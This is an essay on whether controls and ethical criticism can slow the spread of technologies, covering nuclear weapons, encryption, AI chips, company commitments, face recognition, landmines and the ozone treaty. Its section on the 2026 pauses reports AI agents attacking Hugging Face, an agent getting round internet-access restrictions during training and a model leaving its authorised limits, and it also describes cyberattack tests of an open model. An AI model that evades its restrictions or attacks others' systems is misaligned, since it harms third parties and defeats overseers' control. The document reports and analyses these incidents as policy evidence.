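Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts some 31 countries that explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. So about fourteen countries looked into it and went no further, and seven began programmes without getting a usable bomb. Technical difficulty can't explain all of this, because dozens of states now have the money, scientists and engineers to build a bomb. Many don't want one, or don't want one enough to accept the consequences. Controls on uranium may have contributed to this restraint by making a bomb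 more expensive, but so did alliances, the absence of a serious enemy and the other motives for restraint that Maas found in his survey.

Inspectors have found some secret nuclear programmes and missed others. In 2003, IAEA reports described much of a large nuclear programme that Iran had kept secret. But when coalition forces entered Iraq in 1991, they found a complete weapon design and, by CSIS's account, about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a weapon. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The IAEA responded by committing to look for undeclared sites and material as well as checking declared ones, and in 1997 it approved an additional protocol that strengthened inspections. Even so, it largely missed Syria's Al-Kibar facility, which Israel bombed in 2007.

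No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections. North Korea withdrew three years before its first test in 2006, and other governments failed to stop the test despite that warning. This suggests that inspections are a serious obstacle, but it also shows that controls depend heavily on the penalty for leaving the treaty.

Sceptics accept that few NPT members have built nuclear weapons, but they think the treaty had little to do with it. In their view, governments sign because they already don't want such weapons.

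CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a companion essay, explains why it is hard to settle whether the treaty has slowed proliferation. Some countries had no interest in the bomb and signed gladly. Others wanted it, signed under pressure from their allies and were then hindered by inspectors. In others, new leaders wanted the bomb but couldn't leave the treaty their predecessors had signed without alerting everybody. All of these countries have good reason to claim that they never wanted a weapon, so nobody can reliably tell them apart. An ideal experiment would assign treaty membership at random, which is impossible. Of thirteen statistical studies, six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

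The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, and used this estimate along with other variables to pair members in one year with very similar non-members. They estimated that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. We can't calculate the chance over ten years by treating each year as independent, because a country with a weapons programme this year will probably still have one next year.

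The study's main weakness is that matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure. Suppose two countries have the same income, enemies and alliances, but one refuses to sign the treaty because its leader privately wants the bomb. The method would treat the countries as equivalent and attribute the difference in their pursuit of nuclear weapons to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they can't measure every relevant preference, but their tests showed that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The treaty probably did reduce the pursuit of nuclear weapons, although the size of the effect is much less certain than an estimate with two decimal places suggests.

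Controls may also work better on countries that haven't yet started a weapons programme. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the nonproliferation regime discourages states without a nuclear programme from pursuing one, but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. It also found that states with the technical capacity to build a bomb are more likely to abandon a programme, because they could easily restart it. Controls that make restarting harder might therefore make a government less willing to give up its programme. These findings support Suleyman's advice to begin early, at least in the nuclear case.

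Even this success depended on cooperation between two enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised both superpowers and gave them a reason to cooperate. They then bribed and threatened some of their client states into signing the NPT, on terms that let existing nuclear states keep their weapons. According to one work in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

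Nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years, which is a much better record on spread than Suleyman allows. The warheads and accidents he counts against it are good reasons to fear existing arsenals, but they aren't evidence of spread. Controls probably kept some countries from getting the bomb and delayed others, though nobody can say how many.

### Cryptography

In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classed strong encryption products as munitions until 1996, and it generally let companies export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or less. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and 2^88 times as many of the 128-bit keys that Americans could use at home. In 1995 a French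 student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days with spare computing time.

By then strong encryption had spread abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. Because the rules restricted software but not books, his supporters also exported the program legally by printing its source code in books, sending them to Europe and scanning the pages back into a computer. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) includes a short history of export controls that describes the episode as a long debate ending in liberalisation.

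The government had no chokepoint, since anyone with an ordinary computer could run the encryption program and researchers had already published the mathematics. It couldn't detect a copy crossing a border. The penalties mostly threatened American software companies, which obeyed the rules and worried about losing sales to foreign competitors that didn't have to. And the United States had nothing to offer foreigners in return for using weaker encryption, just when online shopping was giving them a reason to want strong encryption.

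The controls had some effect, but mostly on ordinary users, and they achieved very little against the people the government most wanted to stop. For years, a foreign customer who used whatever encryption came with a browser was likely to get the weak version, while a spy or a criminal could download PGP in an afternoon.

### AI chips

Frontier AI resembles both cases. Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train the best models, and very few firms can make those chips. But the finished model is a file, and anyone who gets hold of it can copy it as easily as PGP.

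Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It hasn't applied these rules consistently. In 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions, and then allowed them again a few months later.

The nonproliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more complete system, in which governments would treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officers would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there, and satellite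 images would reveal undeclared sites. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips could face fines, prosecution or a ban on further shipments.

Features built into the chips themselves could supplement export controls. By timing signals from several landmarks, a chip could work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually close enough to identify the country, and shut down if it wasn't allowed there. It could also need regular permission to keep working, so that it could be disabled much like a stolen iPhone. Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose these features, don't expect them to be perfectly secure. Their plan also calls for protecting trained models from hackers, spies and insiders, and building safeguards into the models against malicious use.

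Governments don't fully know where restricted chips end up. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Cases like this show that smugglers can work on a large scale and that investigators sometimes catch them. Seizures can't show what share gets through, because a rise in them could mean more smuggling or better policing.

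A small amount of smuggling matters less for chips than for uranium. Someone who obtains 25 kilograms of missing weapons-grade uranium may have a bomb, but a buyer with a few thousand smuggled chips still can't match a company that trains its models on hundreds of thousands. Chip controls can therefore limit the largest projects even when some chips are smuggled, but they're a poor way to stop small ones.

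Small projects can matter too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that researchers used less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide to develop around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models. He doesn't know of any method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on some AI research, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, but several are not ready to use.

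Researchers also disagree about how well computing power tracks what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation above 95% between the computation used and performance on standard benchmarks. Khlaaf and colleagues reply that developers have built equally capable copies of large models with much less computation. These claims can both be true, because the models with the most computation behind them tend to be the best at any given time, but somebody may reach the same level a year later with a fraction of it. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour computing thresholds but accept that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date, so they suggest that experts revise it regularly. The comparison with uranium fails here because the amount needed for a bomb doesn't shrink every year.

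The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* also has a different target from existing American export controls, which are directed at China. It aims to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival powers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its own chips out of self-interest, just as the United States and Russia cooperated to secure Soviet nuclear material in the 1990s. That's plausible for keeping chips from terrorists. But it's awkward to ask China to help control chips while trying to deny it those chips, and doing so could make it suspicious, much as suspicion led the Baruch Plan to fail.

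### AI models, closed and open

A government can act quickly against a model that stays on its developer's computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. The order was a crude but effective control, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

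Nobody can do this to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, about a month after the order. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models did so on an average of twenty. It also attacked a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

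These results show a lag, but the network test may make it look more reassuring than it is. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, seven attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A full run by the best public models in a similar exercise cost only about £65, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. However, one success in ten attempts is very little evidence for a 10% rate, and the simulated network was weakly defended. The Centre also found that current models produce a lot of detectable activity, which would give a real defender a chance to notice repeated attacks. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do at most, so ordinary users of those models would get less help.

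It's hard to say how much of the lag is due to chip controls, because the test results don't separate their effect from other possible causes, such as open-weight developers having less money. Moonshot produced a model of 2.8 trillion parameters almost four years after the United States began to restrict chip exports to China, so the controls didn't stop Chinese companies from building very capable systems, though they may have slowed them down.

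### How long a cost barrier lasts

Even without any export controls, the cost of training keeps most people from building a frontier model. This barrier wears away as chips and methods improve. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r).

Suppose a capability costs $100 million today and a small group could afford it at $100,000. If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, the price keeps it out of the group's reach for about 6.3 years. If the cost falls by a factor of six, that drops to about 3.9 years. Both rates are assumptions, so these results are an illustration, not a forecast.

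The same formula shows what a control adds if it works by raising the technology's price, for example because smugglers charge more for chips.

| | Costs fall threefold a year | Costs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for $100 million to fall to $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Extra delay if controls double the cost | 8 months | 5 months |
| Extra delay if controls raise the cost tenfold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

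When costs are falling this fast, a control that doubles the price delays the spread of a technology by less than a year. A much longer delay requires making the technology extremely expensive or cutting off the supply altogether. Publication can also end the delay at once. If a company releases its trained model after two years, everyone else pays only to run it, not to train it.

The leading companies keep building better models in the meantime, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced ones multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Even at the bottom of that range, a frontier model would cost nearly $8 billion by the time the $100 million capability had fallen to $100,000 at the slower rate. A country might therefore stay ahead of its rivals for a long time. But the risk that a small group could use AI to design a virus depends on when the group gets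 a model that is good enough, however much better the newest ones are.

So far, controls have only delayed the spread of AI. Governments can withhold a closed model for as long as its developer keeps it secure, and chip controls may have held back some competitors, though nobody has measured well by how much. Neither offers much protection once a comparable open model is out. This is close to Suleyman's claim that people can slow the wave for a while and in certain fields. Nuclear controls have sometimes prevented spread rather than just delaying it. Controls on encryption achieved almost nothing, because there was no scarce input to restrict.

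## What ethical criticism achieves without enforcement

If ethical criticism can't help create control over a technology, critics should wait until controls exist or work on building them instead. If it can, waiting would be a mistake, because legislators may never pass a rule that nobody has argued for. On either view, an objection with no law behind it will usually achieve little at first. The disagreement is over whether it can help create controls later.

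The best evidence that ethics is weak without enforcement comes from computing, where professional bodies and companies have published many codes and promises with no penalty for breaking them. Campaigns over face recognition, nuclear weapons and landmines provide the best evidence against this view.

### Codes and principles

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less only during them. Some of its software engineers raised objections with their managers but didn't go to the authorities, and the company sold the cars anyway. With scandals like this in mind, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a written code of ethics changes what developers say they would do. Their paper, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large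 professional body.

Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and had them read a short version of it. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 short scenarios drawn from real dilemmas, such as how much user data to collect, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

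The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the scenario modelled on Volkswagen, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if the code changed the answers of more than a quarter of them. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. It also recorded intentions, which may differ from what people do under pressure from a manager. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, while others found no effect.

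One result does suggest that ethical criticism can influence decisions. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. But the experimenters didn't decide who knew about the scandal, so these students may just have been more careful. They may also have remembered Volkswagen's punishment, in which case they were responding to enforcement. The scandal had cost the company about $30 billion by 2017.

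AI companies and governments have written their own codes. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 22 major sets of guidelines and examined how far people put them into practice. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 82% covered privacy and 77% covered accountability, but only one included any notes on how to apply its principles technically, and those were few and limited. A developer following the other 21 would have had to work out alone what "fairness" requires of a particular program.

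Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI ethics principles meaningless, because people can't agree on what they require; isolated, because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. Only the last complaint is about enforcement. Giving legal force to a principle that is too vague to apply would mostly produce arguments about what it means. Munn objects to lists of principles in particular, and recommends work on accuracy and auditing instead, which is a more specific kind of ethical criticism.

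### Promises by AI companies

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

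The companies did worst on securing model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% here, and eleven scored zero. Suleyman's argument depends most on this commitment, because it most directly affects how far the technology spreads. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with government.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Most of the commitments didn't require disclosure, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about their security. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many got them because they made no models that generate either. There are also no scores from before the promises to compare these with. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, for example, but they would probably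 have advertised that anyway. Wang and colleagues have shown that the public can't tell whether the promises worked, which is different from showing that they failed.

Anthropic's promise was more specific. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023, reaching certain dangerous capabilities would trigger stricter safeguards, and the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. It removed the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

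- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a RAND report that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

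Competitive pressure underlies all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company says it will still delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead or if its competitors have shown that their safety measures are strong.

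The argument suits Anthropic, since it gives a company that wants to keep selling models a moral reason to do so. It is still reasonable, and close to what Suleyman would predict. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the problem is real but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the old promise was never as firm as many people believed, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. And the promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would have been expensive.

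But the policy did achieve something without enforcement. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, switched them on in May 2025 and kept them after rewriting the policy. Anthropic described the cost of the filters as reasonable, whereas the part of its promise that it dropped might have made it fall behind its competitors.

The policy also influenced other companies and the law. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and say that these became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. Anthropic makes much the same claim, which is more credible because Williams and Freund make it too. So a promise that nobody could enforce helped to produce binding law. Legislators adopted only the easier part of it, though. The new laws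 require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which several already did, but don't require them to pause.

### Face recognition

An audit of face-analysis software is much better evidence of what criticism can do alone. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The audit named the companies as Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, which makes Face++.

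Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original audit hadn't named.

| Program | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
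| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within months, although no law required them to. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests but doesn't prove that publicity made the difference. Nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have improved as well, from a worse start. And after IBM was named, its error rate was not far below that of Kairos, which hadn't been named. Still, the size and speed of the improvements at Microsoft and Megvii are hard to explain if criticism had no effect.

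It helped that the critics were asking for something the companies wanted too. A program that makes fewer mistakes is a better product, and a company can retrain it without losing customers. Whether the police should use face recognition at all is a harder question, because giving up police contracts costs money and a more accurate program may make surveillance more effective.

Companies eventually gave up some of that business. In June 2020, within three weeks of George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its program, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use. The audits had given campaigners specific evidence of harm, but two years had passed since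 the first one, and it took nationwide protests to get all three companies to act in the same week.

Police departments could still buy from other sellers, including Clearview AI, which had built its database from photographs on the internet. As with the haulage firm, when one seller withdraws on ethical grounds, a less scrupulous one can take its business. Some critics therefore went to legislators. San Francisco banned its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition in May 2019, and Boston followed in June 2020. Unlike the companies' restraint, a city's ban applies to every seller, but it covers only the city's own departments.

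The audit worked even though no outside authority could compel compliance. This is consistent with Suleyman's argument, because Microsoft already controlled its software in the broad sense of control, and the critics only had to persuade the company to act. But critics have no reason to wait on that account, since almost every technology in use has an owner they could try to persuade.

### The nuclear taboo

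In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that moral opinion helps explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. She says a taboo developed against using them first, driven largely by anti-nuclear movements and by governments without the bomb. The usual explanation is deterrence, or fear of retaliation, but that doesn't easily explain why the United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, where its opponents had none.

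Her best evidence that the taboo had an effect is that American leaders complained about it. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones and agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. By her account, officials in the Johnson and Nixon years increasingly regarded using nuclear weapons in Vietnam as wrong as well as politically damaging.

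Fear of the consequences could explain much of the same restraint. In Korea the United States had few bombs to spare and few good targets, and nuclear use in either war might have drawn in the Soviet Union or China. Surveys also suggest that the public's moral objections to nuclear weapons are weak. In an experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. But presidents make these decisions with advisers and allies who may feel the taboo more strongly than people answering a survey. The taboo probably made nuclear use less likely, though nobody can separate its effect from that of fear.

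No court or foreign power could have stopped an American president from ordering a nuclear strike on Hanoi, so whatever the taboo achieved, it achieved without enforcement, by influencing one of the few people who could give the order. The release formula for many independent actors suggests that moral opinion would have been much less likely to prevent a strike if thousands of people could have ordered one.

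### The campaign against landmines

Antipersonnel mines are cheap and simple, and by the early 1990s armies all over the world had stockpiles of them. Suleyman's argument implies that criticism would change little in this situation. In 1992 a group of charities and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They publicised the deaths and amputations that mines cause for decades after a war, and argued that the military benefit was too small to justify this harm.

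Governments first tried to deal with mines through an existing UN weapons convention, where every decision needed consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on only modest restrictions. That October, Canada invited any country that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one within about a year. Campaigners helped to draft the text and lobbied governments to join, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The organisers got a much stronger treaty by not waiting for China, Russia and the United States, but this left out some of the countries that mattered most.

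The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It has no standing inspectorate like the one that checks nuclear sites, so the campaign itself does much of the monitoring and publishes an annual report. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, and 157 of the 162 members report having none. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign and is hardly neutral about its success, but the destruction of stockpiles is a more concrete result than most ethical campaigns can show.

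The campaign seems to have influenced at least one country that never joined the treaty. The United States kept its right to use mines, mainly because of the Korean peninsula. Yet *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country used them only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also produced no new ones, and transferred none of the banned kind until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Military reasons, such as better alternatives, may also have played a part. The restraint lasted two decades, but it depended on who was in office. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere in the world.

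Criticism clearly helped bring about control in this case. In 1992 there was no general ban to enforce, and campaigners did much to create one. If they had accepted that control must come first, they would have had nothing to do.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They cite the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus and say their forces need "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*). Finland's prime minister took the same position in April. The five countries notified the United Nations on the dates listed in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), and each withdrawal took effect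 six months later.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The treaty doesn't allow a country at war to withdraw, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would suspend the treaty instead, which the treaty doesn't allow either. Ukraine has since made and used new antipersonnel mines, including some it drops from drones. The other members rejected the suspension and expressed "regret" at the five withdrawals, but did little more.

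Only five states have left a treaty with 166 members, but most of the others had no strong reason to want mines, so a better test is how the treaty holds among members that feel threatened. All five were among the eight European members that border Russia. Of the other three, Ukraine is breaking the treaty's rules, while Norway and Russia's ally Belarus have stayed in without doing so. This pattern is consistent with Dafoe's theory of military competition, which predicts that governments will keep a norm while it demands little of them and abandon it when they believe their survival is at stake.

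Campaigners had persuaded governments partly by arguing that mines were of little military use. The war also made that claim harder for the Polish and Finnish governments to believe, because dense Russian minefields did a great deal to slow Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, so they don't show that antipersonnel mines were decisive.

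Some governments under attack have drawn the opposite conclusion. Lebanon had put off joining since the early 2000s because of its security situation. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the country joined on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict. Lebanon has at least 15 square kilometres of land contaminated with antipersonnel mines, so it knows the harm well. It has never produced them, so it gives up less than Poland would.

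The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty show that limits won through criticism can be lost, but not that enforced limits would have lasted. North Korea wanted a bomb badly enough to leave the nuclear treaty despite its inspectors and sanctions. If the mine ban treaty had punished countries for leaving, Finland might have stayed, but it also might not have joined in 2012.

The treaty has also left the departing countries with fewer mines. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028, two years after it left. It has to make them because it destroyed its old ones. Poland wants almost 15 million, more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed since the 1990s. If it gets them, Poland alone will have undone a large part of the campaign's most measurable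 achievement.

### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026 AI companies held back some of their own work, although no law required it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. In response, OpenAI paused most work that lets its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,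 a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The timing suggests that incidents were the main reason the companies stopped training AI agents. Critics had warned for years that agents might escape their test environments, but the companies kept training them. They stopped within days or weeks of finding that agents had escaped. Self-interest would explain much of this, because a company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits and angry customers, and can't easily sell its next model.

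Fear of new laws is a less convincing explanation for the pauses. Anthropic had complained in February that the federal government was paying little attention to safety, and a company that expects no regulation has little reason to pause to avoid it. Existing law may have worried the companies more, since breaking into computers is already a crime and the victims can sue. If so, the threat of enforcement played some part in the pauses.

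Criticism probably contributed indirectly to the pauses. Years of argument about dangerous capabilities had led both companies to employ people who test for them and to write down what would count as a warning sign, so staff knew what to do with a bad result. Without those tests, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra and learned about its behaviour from customers.

Anthropic paused six months after dropping its general promise to pause. That promise had concerned an open-ended halt that might have let competitors overtake the company. The actual pause lasted several weeks, covered only part of its work, and came while its main rival was also holding back. Voluntary restraint is much easier to sustain under those conditions. Neither company's pause bound other developers, and any that had suffered no embarrassing incident were free to continue.

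## What benefit-harm analysis does before and after control exists

The AI companies that paused work in 2026 did so after their own agents had misbehaved. Benefit-harm analysis is supposed to help people act before anything goes wrong. In Suleyman's view, it achieves little until somebody can enforce its conclusions. But enforcers have to know what to restrict and how tightly, so control may also depend on analysis.

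Control has come both before and after analysis of benefits and harms. Governments weighed the costs and benefits of restricting CFCs before they agreed on a treaty, but biologists halted some genetic research before anyone had measured its risks. In 2024 a group of scientists went further and asked that no one build a kind of bacterium that doesn't exist yet.

### The Collingridge dilemma

People can change a technology most easily before they know its harms. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the technology policy researcher David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". People learn of the harms late because many effects appear only when a technology is used on a large scale, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA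 Law Review.

The dilemma gives Suleyman a good reason to start control early. It is also a problem for his position, because an early regulator knows little about which uses will cause harm and may restrict harmless ones.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could notice early and fix cheaply, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. If nobody rides a city's twenty new buses, the city can sell them, which it couldn't do with a metro tunnel. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), a review of his work, explains that he was especially wary of large projects that take years to build and need their own infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations. Planners could also miss a mistake because their own decisions made the forecast seem right. If they expected people to use more electricity, they built more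 power stations, and people then used the extra supply.

Keeping a technology correctable is a modest form of control that doesn't require knowing the harms in advance. People still have to keep looking for harms, since they can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed. Some technologies, such as open-weight models, can't be kept correctable.

Genus and Stirling think the word "control" hides a political question. Collingridge asked whether we can control our technology, and they question the word "our" when they quote him. The companies and officials already committed to a technology usually have the most say over it, and the experts who assess it often work for them. Collingridge wanted to include people who are normally left out, but he didn't say how to decide who is affected or how a poor neighbourhood could overrule a large company.

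Genus and Stirling would rather make innovators answer to the public. They would judge innovators on what people can check now, such as whether decisions are open and reversible, rather than on forecasts of a technology's effects. They accept that small, reversible steps may be too slow for a problem like climate change.

The people who control a technology's spread also decide what to use that control for. If a government sets up a licensing office before any public debate, its officials will weigh the benefits and harms in private.

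### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers first put CFCs in refrigerators because they seemed much safer than the alternatives, which could catch fire or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which could destroy the ozone that protects people from sunlight. Other scientists had already estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

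No government controlled CFCs on environmental grounds at the time, and the main producers had strong reasons to resist. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". But within a few years American consumers had cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants in most of them. Both happened before anyone had found a hole in the ozone layer.

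An international agreement took much longer. European governments doubted the science and wanted to protect their own producers, especially Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries. In 1985 scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. American officials still disagreed about what to ask for. The EPA wanted deep cuts, while the White House budget office was sceptical.

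The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that cost-benefit analysis did a lot to settle the dispute. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than controls would cost, even on industry's own estimate of the cost. One of the senior American participants called the study "a major break". The EPA reached a similar conclusion, with these figures for the United States in 1985 dollars:

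| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | None | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | None | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

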